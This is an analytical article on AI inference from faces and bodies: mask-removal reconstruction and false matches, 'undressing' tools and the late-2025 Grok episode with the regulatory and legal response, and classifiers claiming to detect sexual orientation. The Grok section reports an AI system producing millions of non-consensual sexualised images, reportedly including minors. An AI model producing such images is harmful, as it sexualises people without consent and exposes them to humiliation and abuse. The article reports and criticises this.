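Their scores for strangers, which average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.08, allow a rough estimate. A score of 0.40, about average for a senator's reconstructed face, is 4.5 standard deviations higher. On a bell curve, about 3.4 in a million values are that high, so a search through ten million people of the same sex and race would find about 34 strangers who resemble the reconstruction at least as much as the right person does. With an ordinary photograph that scored 0.71, the same search would find none.

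The real number could be quite different. Relatives and look-alikes make high scores more common than a bell curve predicts, and nobody has shown that a partly invented face scores against strangers the way a photograph does. A loose threshold would produce many more false matches, since more than 1% of strangers would pass at 0.2. Ten million is also a modest size for a search. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, claimed a database of more than 10 billion images around the time it announced mask removal in 2021, according to IT Business Edge's *Facial Recognition Crosses a Line with Mask Removal Features*.

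In 2025, the activist Dominick Skinner told Politico that his group had publicly named at least 20 masked ICE officials (Ng, *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*). The group's AI tool generates a guess at the uncovered face from video stills, and volunteers run the guesses through face-search sites such as PimEyes. Skinner said the method works if at least 35% of the face is visible, but that about 60% of results lead to wrong matches. Volunteers check each name in another way before publishing it.

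These are his own estimates, and Politico didn't verify the identifications. The estimates suggest that an unmasked picture can sometimes produce a useful lead, but that most of the people it points to are uninvolved. In Minneapolis, people published the name before anyone had checked it.

### Would a better model remove the limit?

Newer models have replaced the ones that Cooper and Farid tested, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the newer ones. Cooper and Farid anticipate the objection that better models might reconstruct faces more accurately. They answer that these models work by statistical inference, so a reconstructed face is "at best a good guess" about what the person probably looks like.

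This argument shows that a limit exists, but not where it lies. If two people have nearly identical eyes and foreheads but different jaws, even a very good model can't determine from the upper half which jaw is behind the mask. But a better model could learn more about how upper and lower faces go together, so its guesses would be closer on average. On the same cropped faces, Gemini scored 0.52 and ChatGPT only 0.34, so ChatGPT, at least, was well below what was possible, though part of its deficit may come from redrawing the visible half. A newer model could plausibly score above 0.52 while still inventing the mouth.

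Ding and colleagues provide some evidence about what raises the score. They compared nine inpainting programs on celebrity faces with large regions covered. A general inpainting model from 2022, which had no other photographs of the person, scored 0.326 for similarity to the true face. The other eight could use several photographs of the same person, and they scored between 0.615 and 0.766. (The team used a different recognition program from Cooper and Farid, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.)

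Realism doesn't explain the difference in identity scores. On FID, an automatic measure of how natural a set of pictures looks (lower is better), the 2022 model scored 8.79, close to the best program's 7.90 and better than several programs that had the extra photographs. Human raters gave its realism 2.9 out of 5, against 4.4 for the best. But two of the programs with extra photographs had much worse FID scores, 15.86 and 17.50, and still scored about twice as high as the 2022 model on identity. The comparison can't show how a 2026 model would do without extra photographs, because the only program tested that way was four years old.

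Extra photographs help repair a damaged picture of a known person, but they don't help identify an unknown one, because someone has to know whose photographs to supply. The program built by Santos and colleagues, for example, receives a list of numbers that describes the person's face. In their tests, the list came from the unmasked version of the same picture, and adding it to the same underlying model raised the similarity score from 0.385 to 0.611. When the team combined one person's masked picture with another person's list, the program could draw a substantially different face. An investigator who supplied a suspect's photographs could therefore get a face that resembled the suspect even if someone else was behind the mask.

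A model's training data may also include photographs of the masked person. Senators appear in thousands of published photographs, so a future model might identify one from the eyes and draw the mouth as it appears in those photographs. It would then score higher on a test like Cooper and Farid's, but it would do no better with people who weren't in its training data.

### Matching only what is visible

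Some earlier studies found that inpainting, or filling in the covered part of a masked face, helps recognition software. In *Face Mask Removal with Region-attentive Face Inpainting* (2024), ArcFace was 70.0% accurate on masked faces, 73.9% on inpainted faces and 76.4% on the original unmasked faces. MobileFaceNet, a smaller program, was 68.3% accurate on masked faces, 75.7% on inpainted faces and 77.6% on unmasked faces. *Learning Representations for Masked Facial Recovery* (2022) also reports consistent improvements on three standard tests.

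Inpainting can't have recovered the hidden mouths, so the gain probably has another cause. Recognition programs trained mostly on uncovered faces may process the cloth as part of the face. If so, an ordinary-looking mouth, even a wrong one, would cause fewer errors than a mask.

Filling in the covered part of a face doesn't reliably help recognition programs. *Masked Face Recognition with Generative-to-Discriminative Representations* (2024) found that one program did worse on inpainted faces than on masked ones. *Does Generative Face Completion Help Face Recognition?* (2019) found that filling in small covered areas helped, but much less when hats or caps covered the edge of the face. It suggests that too much of the face was missing, or that the program had trained on the wrong kinds of covering.

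Software can also ignore the mask and match the visible part of the face. In 2020, NIST tested 89 recognition programs from before the pandemic on 6.2 million photographs, adding digital masks to some of the faces. According to the security association ASIS International, the most accurate programs failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and 5% of people with them. Some otherwise competitive programs failed on 20% to 50% of masked people. Later that year, NIST reported that some developers' newer software was clearly better.

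*MGFace* (Che, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further. Its program first checks whether a face has a mask. If so, it compares the pictures patch by patch and relies on the upper face, without drawing a mouth.

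## Removing clothes from a photographed person

"Undressing" software takes a photograph of a clothed person and produces one in which that person appears naked. It keeps the face and invents the body. Like mask-removal tools, it generally uses inpainting to fill the covered region, where the photograph recorded cloth rather than skin.

A clothed photograph contains some clues about the body. A fitted shirt shows roughly how broad someone's shoulders are, and the face and hands show skin tone. But Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that the software needs only an ordinary portrait, so the input may not show the body at all.

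The rest comes from the prior. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 people have a scar on the abdomen, and nothing in a clothed photograph hints at which people have one. A program that always draws the most likely abdomen will never draw a scar. A program that draws from the posterior will put scars on about 30 of the 1,000, but it will choose them at random, so on average only about one of those 30 people actually has a scar (30 × 0.03 = 0.9). The result therefore tells a viewer nothing about the person's body that the clothed photograph didn't already show.

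### Sold as X-ray vision

The first widely known program of this kind, DeepNude, went on sale in June 2019. Samantha Cole exposed it for Vice's technology site, Motherboard. The anonymous developer told her that old magazine advertisements for X-ray glasses had inspired him. The program's logo, a man in spiral glasses, was a tribute to them.

DeepNude generated bodies based on more than 10,000 photographs of naked women, whereas a real X-ray passes through cloth and records what is behind it. When Cole gave the program a picture of a man, it drew female genitals. The paid version stamped the word "FAKE" in a corner of each picture. The developer withdrew the program within days of Cole's article, but other people soon offered similar tools.

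Undressing websites continued to advertise their pictures as views of the real person. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which his office said had received 200 million visits in six months. One site had advertised itself as a quicker way than dating to "get her nudes", although only the face in such a picture is the woman's own.

### False revelation and sexual humiliation

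A customer or later viewer who believes that promise thinks they have seen the woman's body, or that she posed for the picture. This false revelation may lead an employer to dismiss her, or a blackmailer to threaten to send the picture to her family. Because the wrong depends on a mistaken belief, a label can prevent it if viewers notice and accept the label.

A fake nude can humiliate a woman even if nobody believes it is real. Somebody has used her face to make a sexual picture without her agreement, and other people look at it, pass it round or send it to her. A label saying the picture is AI-generated gives her no new information, because she already knows the body isn't hers.

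In practice the two wrongs overlap. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, list reputational, professional and economic harm and a deep loss of trust among the risks to people depicted. A label may reduce the damage to someone's reputation or job, but not reliably. A school can know that a picture of a teacher is fake and still worry that pupils are sharing it. A label is less likely to reduce the loss of trust, because that can come from learning that somebody, perhaps a friend or colleague, was willing to make the picture.

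One could reasonably object to separating the wrongs this way. Most people would probably say that a lifelike picture humiliates someone more than a crude cartoon does, which suggests that humiliation depends partly on whether viewers might believe the picture. Another possible explanation is that realism makes a picture more vivid even for viewers who know it is fake, just as a realistic film can be more disturbing than a cartoon. But some of the humiliation may also come from the fear that somebody will take the picture for real. A label could relieve that fear, at least while it stays attached.

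### Does a label make the picture less wrong?

The most direct evidence comes from *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021), in which a representative sample of US adults judged deepfake videos. Some of the videos were pornographic, and some carried a label saying that they were fictional. The label made the other videos seem substantially less wrong, but not the pornographic ones, which participants considered extremely harmful.

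The result for the other videos shows that participants had noticed the label and cared about it. They seem to have treated a non-sexual deepfake mainly as a false statement, which a label corrects, and a sexual one as a different kind of wrong.

In a follow-up study, people judged sexual deepfakes to be about as harmful as genuine intimate pictures shared without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Only the genuine pictures reveal something true about a person's body, so the objection to deepfakes can't rest mainly on what viewers learn.

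Kugler and Pace therefore argue that US courts should treat sexual deepfakes like genuine intimate pictures shared without consent, which states can ban without showing that anyone was deceived. They see defamation law as suited to non-sexual deepfakes because it deals with false statements of fact, so clearly labeling a deepfake as fake would often defeat a claim.

However, the participants were members of the public judging what had happened to somebody else, and they mostly had face-swapped videos in mind. Opinion is also less uniform than the US results may suggest. The consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the UK police's chief scientific adviser. *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes* (Jacques, 2025) reports that about 25% either thought it legally and morally acceptable to make,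 sell, share or watch a sexual deepfake of someone who hadn't consented, or were neutral on the question. The survey didn't compare labelled pictures with unlabelled ones, but its questions were explicitly about deepfakes, so the majority who objected knew the pictures were fake.

People who have been depicted are harder to study. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, about 350 (2.2%) said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. Such a survey shows how common the experience is, but not whether a label would have made it easier to bear. Researchers can't ethically test this by making sexual pictures of people against their will, so they have to rely on what happens outside the laboratory.

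### The Grok pictures

The largest known case began in late December 2025, when users of X started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the people depicted included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and users worked from ordinary photos already online.

Grok's own account posted many of the results in public replies, so anyone who saw them there could tell that an AI system had made them. The pictures still caused a scandal in several countries. People mostly complained that Grok had sexualised people without their consent, rather than that viewers had mistaken the pictures for real ones. This fits Kugler and Pace's result, although people could also mistake copies reposted elsewhere for real photos.

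Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics estimated the scale from a sample of 50,000 public posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

A larger estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days, and classed about 65% of them as sexualised. Scaled up, that is about three million. In the same sample it found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which gives

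101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites this figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but it is an estimate, not a minimum. It was scaled up from only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted images of people in underwear and swimwear as "sexualised", so some may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

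The group that estimated three million didn't examine what users had asked for, so its total includes images of people whom Grok invented from a written description, and may include images of people who had consented. But neither estimate covers images that users made privately.

X responded with restrictions rather than labels. By 15 January it had told the UK's online-safety regulator that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. It also said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A person's protection therefore depended partly on local law.

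Despite the restrictions, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected US official still on Grok's website in June 2026, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports. SpaceX, which by then owned Grok's developer xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock-market listing.

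### What the investigations have found

Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its measures (Ofcom, 2026). According to The Media Leader, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block access to the service. As of February, it had not issued a notice of contravention to X or xAI (Ofcom, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*).

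Ofcom's investigation at first also covered X's duty to keep children from seeing pornography. To move the case faster, Ofcom now concentrates on X's duty to protect people in the UK from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. In August 2026, a provisional notice was still only a possible next step, and X would have the right to respond before any final decision.

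The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, although the chatbot was part of the platform. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

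California's attorney general and the UK Information Commissioner's Office also opened investigations. Nearly a year after the pictures appeared, the main official findings are still pending, and the clearest change has been to the law.

### What the law prohibits

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexual "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends harm or the publication causes it. Psychological harm is enough, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone believed the picture was real. The Act doesn't cover making a picture and keeping it private. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

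The Act does not list disclosure as a defence, but a defendant could argue that the word "FAKE" across a picture keeps it from being a digital forgery. The definition covers only pictures that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, could not distinguish from authentic ones. Courts would have good reason to reject this argument and ask instead how realistic the depicted person looks, since otherwise anyone could escape the law by adding a stamp.

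UK law goes further because it also covers creation. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024, and creating one of an adult, or asking someone else to create it, has been an offence since February 2026. The picture must appear to be a photograph of the person, and a caption doesn't change whether it does. A reasonable excuse is a defence, but labelling the picture is not.

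Opponents of criminalising the creation of these pictures can say that a picture nobody else sees is close to a private fantasy, which the law leaves alone. McGlynn and Toparlak argue that the lack of a criminal penalty suggests that making them is normal and acceptable. They add that an offence would make the pictures clearly illegal, which would give regulators more power over platforms. Unlike a fantasy, a picture is also a file that its owner can share later or lose control of.

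In January 2026 the UK government also confirmed plans to ban undressing tools themselves. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, notes that this raised a question about general systems such as Grok, which have many other uses. In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

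The EU answers the question about general systems in some detail. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a ban to the AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. For a provider, the ban applies in two situations:

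- The provider intends the system to produce such images.
- The system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them.

A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, so an accidental result doesn't count.

The regulation also covers realistic depictions of invented bodies. It counts a depiction as realistic if it shows the person in a credible, lifelike way, whether or not it matches their actual appearance. A provider therefore can't defend an undressing tool by arguing that its images don't show the person's real body. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

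Labelling an undressed picture as AI-generated also does not exempt it from the ban, because the exception depends on consent. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI Act's duty to label AI-generated content began to apply to systems already on the market on the same day as the ban. A picture can therefore meet that duty and still break the ban. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called removing such content afterwards, or being transparent about it, "not nearly enough".

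Neither a label nor the child's agreement makes a sexual image of a child legal. UK law treats indecent computer-made "pseudo-photographs" of children as illegal abuse material, and US federal law covers sexually explicit images that someone has altered to show an identifiable child. The EU ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material makes exceptions only for activities that national law permits, such as criminal investigations, and not for consent.

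The EU ban on images of adults excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok pictures that prompted the outcry showed people in underwear or swimwear, so the ban probably wouldn't cover many of them. The US Act has a similar limit. UK law is broader, since it treats breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear as exposed.

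National authorities and the Commission's AI Office can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how undressing apps reach people through their services. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

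## Inferring sexual orientation from a face

The best-known example of trait inference, or guessing a personal trait from a photograph, is *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. It described a program that told photographs of gay people from photographs of straight people much better than human judges did. The Economist featured the work on its cover, while the LGBTQ organisations GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called it "junk science", according to *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell. The word "detecting" in Wang and Kosinski's title suggests that the face contains a person's orientation and that the program found it. Critics disputed what the program had picked up from the photographs and what its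 scores meant for any one person.

### How the program worked

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 pictures from public profiles on a US dating website. They inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partner they were seeking, and about half the pictures showed people seeking a same-sex partner. Everyone in the sample was white, and the study left out bisexual people.

The researchers relied on VGGFace, an existing face-recognition network, instead of training a new one. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, describes the procedure, having rebuilt the program for a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria:

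1. Software finds the face and crops the picture around it.
2. VGGFace turns the face into 4,096 numbers. Its makers had trained it to tell 2,622 celebrities apart.
3. A standard statistical method compresses the 4,096 numbers to 500.
4. A formula called logistic regression turns the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

The formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀x₅₀₀))

The x's are the 500 numbers for one face. Training sets the constant b and the weights w so that, as far as possible, gay people's photographs get high scores and straight people's get low ones. The researchers used separate formulas for men and women and tested each on photographs that weren't used to train it.

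None of the 500 numbers stands for anything as simple as jaw width or a pair of glasses, so nobody can tell from the weights what the program relied on. This is why the argument about it has lasted so long.

### What 81% means

With one photograph per person, the program scored 81% for men and 71% for women. With five, it scored 91% and 83%. Human judges scored 61% and 54% on the same kind of task.

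The 81% is an AUC (area under the curve), not the share of men whom the program classified correctly. It is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen gay man from the test photographs than to a randomly chosen straight man. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

Suppose two gay men get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three straight men get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a gay man with a straight man, and the gay man has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. To label the men individually, somebody has to choose a cutoff. If everyone above 0.5 counts as gay, three of the five labels are correct (60%). Raising the cutoff to 0.7 makes four correct (80%) but leaves the AUC at 83%.

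The pair test is also easier than the task people usually imagine, because exactly one person in each pair is gay. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 81% corresponds to classifying about 73% of each group correctly.

Even Kosinski and Wang have blurred the distinction between accuracy and AUC. In their *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, they accept the objection that calling every man straight would be right about 93% of the time and so beat their program's 91%. But that 91% is an AUC, and a program that gave every man the same score would have an AUC of only 50%.

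### The base-rate problem

About half the people in the test photographs were gay. The share is much smaller in the general population, so a positive result there is less likely to be correct.

Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 are gay, and a test is right 80% of the time for both gay and straight people. It correctly flags 40 of the 50 gay people. It also wrongly flags 20% of the 950 straight people, which is 190. Of the 230 people it flags, only 40 are gay, or 17%. In the formula that Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) use in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*,

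P(gay | flagged) = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β)) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

Here p is the base rate, α is how often the test is right about gay people and β is how often it is right about straight people. The test is informative, since a flag raises the probability that someone is gay from 5% to 17%. But anyone who treated a flag as proof would be wrong about five times out of six. With the 73% that corresponds to the one-photograph result for men, the probability after a flag falls to about 13%.

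Gelman and colleagues work through an example with a more accurate test. If 4% of people are gay and the test is right 90% of the time for both gay and straight people, 27% of the people it flags are gay. Even a test that flagged every gay person would have to classify about 96% of straight people correctly for half the people it flags to be gay.

Kosinski and Wang give their own example of a realistic population in the *Author Note*. They imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and an AUC of 91%, about what their program achieved with five photographs per man. They then select only the men with the highest scores. The last column of the table is an estimate for an AUC of 81%, the result with one photograph, and assumes the same bell curves as before. (Applied to an AUC of 91%, the same method gives 9, 22 and 44, close to their figures.)

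| Men selected | Gay men expected by chance | Gay men found, AUC 91% | Gay men found, AUC 81% (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.7 | 9 | 6 |
| Top 30 | 2.1 | 23 | 14 |
| Top 100 | 7 | 47 | 30 |

Kosinski and Wang rightly point out that this is far better than picking men at random, and nine correct guesses out of ten would worry anyone who keeps his orientation private. But a program that selects ten men misses 61 of the 70 gay men, and one that selects 100 men is wrong about 53 of those it selects. The example also assumes that the program would rank men in general as well as it ranked users of one dating site, and that it has five photographs of each man.

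People make the same mistake without a computer. Leuner describes a 2010 study by Christopher Olivola and Alexander Todorov in which participants assumed that 90% of people were heterosexual. People judging photographs in the same study guessed "heterosexual" only 60% of the time.

### Hormones or eyeshadow?

Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces their program rated most likely to be gay or straight. The average gay man had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the average straight man, while the average lesbian had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the average straight woman. The researchers linked these differences to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that unusual hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

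Their main evidence was a second program that used only the positions of points on the face. With five photographs per person, it had an AUC of 85% for men and 70% for women. The outline of the face alone, which people can't easily change, gave 75% and 63%.

They also argued that VGGFace was built to recognise the same person in different pictures, so its numbers should mostly reflect lasting features. Heat maps of the areas that influenced the score highlighted the face rather than the background.

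Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, two researchers at Google and a psychologist at Princeton, saw differences in style in the same average faces. The straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, the gay man wore glasses, and the straight man had more facial hair and darker skin. To find out whether such differences were common, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits.

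The answers matched the pictures. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than their same-sex-attracted peers to have a beard, moustache or goatee. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that low exposure to male hormones might explain the sparser beards, but same-sex-attracted men in their forties had as much facial hair as other men, which fashion explains better than hormones. Straight men were also more likely to work outdoors, which could explain their darker skin in the pictures.

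The critics then tried to predict orientation from the answers alone. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, tossing a coin if both or neither did, and were right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the program's 71% from a photograph. Lesbians were also about four times as likely as straight women to be over six feet tall, but so few women are that tall that guessing by height was right only 51% of the time.

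The critics suggested that camera angle explained the apparent differences in face shape. A picture taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they suspected that straight men take more of their selfies from that angle. They also cited tests by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, which showed that VGGFace's numbers capture temporary features as well as lasting ones. A classifier using those numbers could tell a happy expression from a neutral one 92% of the time and identified heads turned to the right without error.

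The survey shows that presentation could produce a result like the program's for women, but not that the program used those cues, because the people surveyed weren't the people in the photographs. The 70% also applies only to women, and the program's result was ten points higher for men.

### Replications with controls

Leuner repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from three dating websites, showing people from many countries. The table compares the AUCs.

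| What the program used | Wang and Kosinski, men | Wang and Kosinski, women | Leuner, men | Leuner, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, one photograph | 81% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Face, three photographs | 88% | 76% | 78% | 88% |
| Face shape only | 85% (five photographs) | 70% (five photographs) | 68% (three photographs) | 81% (three photographs) |
| Face shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, one photograph | – | – | 63% | 72% |

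Leuner then tested some of the critics' explanations. The AUC for men was still 67% with equal numbers of bearded and clean-shaven men in each group, and also with equal numbers of men with and without glasses, so neither beards nor glasses alone explain the result. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation, although Leuner had already removed pictures in which the head was tilted or turned too far.

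In another test, Leuner used pairs of photographs in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had varied the angle, glasses, make-up or facial hair to look more stereotypically gay or straight. Each program gave the same label to both pictures of each person. But there were only three people, and a program could have produced matching labels by relying on anything that stayed the same between the two pictures, including the lighting and the colour of the clothes.

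Other results fit the hormone explanation poorly. In the original study, the outline of the face predicted orientation as well as or better than any other part. In Leuner's study, the outline was among the weakest predictors and the eyes were the best. The 5-by-5-pixel pictures, which contain 25 blotches of colour and no visible nose or jaw, predicted orientation as well as the detailed measurements of face shape did.

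Leuner's data also had a serious weakness. All the straight people's photographs came from one website, while more than 90% of the gay people's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two sites that served only gay men or only lesbians. A program could therefore score well by recognising how each website compressed or resized its pictures. Leuner mentions compression as a possible cause of the result with blurred pictures, and balancing the beards and glasses wouldn't remove differences in compression.

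Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, tested the role of presentation more directly by covering more and more of each dating-site picture until only a thin border of background remained. The border alone still predicted orientation better than chance. Three numbers, the average brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture, also predicted it better than chance. Gay men's pictures were brighter on average than straight men's.

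Hormones don't shape the border of background around a face, so at least part of the signal in such photographs comes from how people take and choose them. This doesn't contradict the heat maps, because a program given the whole face may still rely mostly on it. In a dissertation from the same year, *Where Do We Come From?*, Dawei Wang names shortcut learning as one reason AI tools are less powerful than people imagine. In shortcut learning, a program relies on a cue that merely happens to go with the right answer.

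Kosinski and Wang count both studies as successful replications. Both do support the claim that a program can sort such photographs better than chance, but neither supports a biological cause. Kosinski and Wang now say that their own study was never about the origins of sexual orientation and that its findings are merely consistent with the hormone theory. This is more cautious than their statement, quoted in The Conversation, that the results provided "strong support" for the theory.

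### What standardised photographs add

The best way to separate face shape from presentation is to photograph everyone the same way. Neither Wang and Kosinski nor Leuner had such pictures. The evidence from human judges is mixed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which people did no better than chance when the pictures were well controlled. In one early study of social media, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures posted by friends. But Gelman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24 students were right 60% of the time about faces without glasses or jewellery.

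Kosinski (2021) later studied political views in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*. Using profile pictures of more than a million people, he reported an AUC of 72% for telling liberals from conservatives, and 69% when he compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair together gave only 59%, but he conceded that better measurements of such changeable features might account for the whole effect.

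For *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) photographed 591 people in a laboratory, controlling their expression, head position and how they presented themselves. Their faces were still linked to their political orientation. According to PsyPost, the human raters' guesses had a correlation of 0.21 with people's actual views, and the program did about as well. That correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation between people and, by a rough conversion, corresponds to an AUC of about 60%.

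Kosinski told PsyPost that much of the signal in ordinary profile pictures probably comes from choices such as expression and self-presentation, but that the laboratory result suggests a link with stable facial features too. That reading is reasonable for political views, and it makes a similar link for sexual orientation more plausible, but it can't show that one exists or how large it would be.

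### Which claims survive

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as if they were one.

The evidence still supports the claim that dating-site photographs contain a statistical signal of sexual orientation. Three researchers or teams found one, and Gelman and colleagues, among the sharpest critics, don't reject the classification results. The size of the original effect remains less certain. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, presents an anonymous reanalysis of the data Wang and Kosinski shared. The reanalysis couldn't reproduce the published numbers of gay men and lesbians, and it found AUCs below 57% after reshuffling the data. Gelman hadn't checked it himself. The shared files also contain added noise and reordered face data, though according to their notes this should make only a minimal difference.

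The claim that the signal transfers to other settings has less support. Wang and Kosinski also tried their program on about 900 Facebook pictures of white men who were looking for male partners and had liked pages such as "I love being gay". They describe the accuracy as comparable, while Gelman and colleagues say the program worked less well on these pictures. These men were as open about their orientation as the dating-site users. People who hide their orientation may present themselves differently, and they have the most to lose from exposure.

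Leuner's study trained new programs on new photographs, so it doesn't show whether the original program would work on them. Kosinski did test this kind of transfer for political views. Programs trained on one group of users and tested on another had an average AUC of 68%, only a few points lower than when both sets of pictures came from the same group.

A program cannot reveal a particular person's sexual orientation from a photograph. The photograph shifts the odds that someone is gay, but for most people not far enough to make "gay" the more likely answer. With a very high score, "gay" may be the more likely answer, but the person could still be an exception. Gelman and colleagues suggest that classifiers should at least have a third category for uncertain cases. When few of the people being classified are gay, a program that accurately reported its uncertainty would have to put nearly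 everyone it might otherwise flag in that category.

### What current models do when asked

Anyone can now ask a vision-language model to guess a person's sexual orientation from a photograph, without building a classifier. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested a Gemini model and a GPT model on 150 AI-generated faces, asking whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused to answer, usually with the explanation that appearance doesn't show orientation. When the researchers showed two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, much like the pair test behind the AUC, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%.

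Refusal rates vary widely between models. *VISTA* (2026) recorded how often six vision-language models declined to describe or judge people in pictures, though not specifically their sexual orientation. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any ethnic group. Qwen2-VL refused between 35% and 51% of the time and Phi-3.5-Vision between 49% and 65%, and both refused most often when the person was Asian. Developers' rules on sensitive inferences explain some of these differences, but a model that refuses to guess may still have associations it could guess from.

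Datta and colleagues exposed those associations by asking the two models for pictures instead of answers. They took 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked the models to make each person look gay or straight and like a member of one of four ethnic groups. They told the models not to add flags, symbols or extra people, because in a pilot study the models had added rainbow pins and romantic partners. Gemini almost never refused. GPT refused 17% to 30% of the requests, depending on the collection the face came from, and refused more often when asked to make the person look gay.

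The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right for 83% to 84% of Gemini's pictures and 87% to 88% of GPT's. When both sets of pictures came from the same kind of request, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance.

These figures are higher than Wang and Kosinski's 81%, but the people in the pictures don't exist, so they have no sexual orientation. The classifiers had learned what the image models draw when a request contains the word "gay". Such a classifier could give a high score to a real person who matched that stereotype, whatever their orientation. High accuracy on labelled pictures therefore doesn't by itself show that a program has found something true about people.

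The associations can also affect answers that never mention orientation. Datta and colleagues asked the models for short character sketches of the people in the altered pictures. The sketches differed systematically depending on the identity in the earlier request, even though the pictures started from the same face.

### Was publishing a warning or an endorsement?

Kosinski and Wang say they hesitated to publish their study but did so because people deserved to know about the risk. Companies and governments already had face-recognition software and billions of photographs, and the study used only public data and standard tools. Kosinski and Wang deny having built a tool for invading privacy. They also point to Kosinski's 2013 paper on how Facebook "likes" reveal personal traits, and say that Facebook stopped showing likes publicly by default within weeks of the paper's publication.

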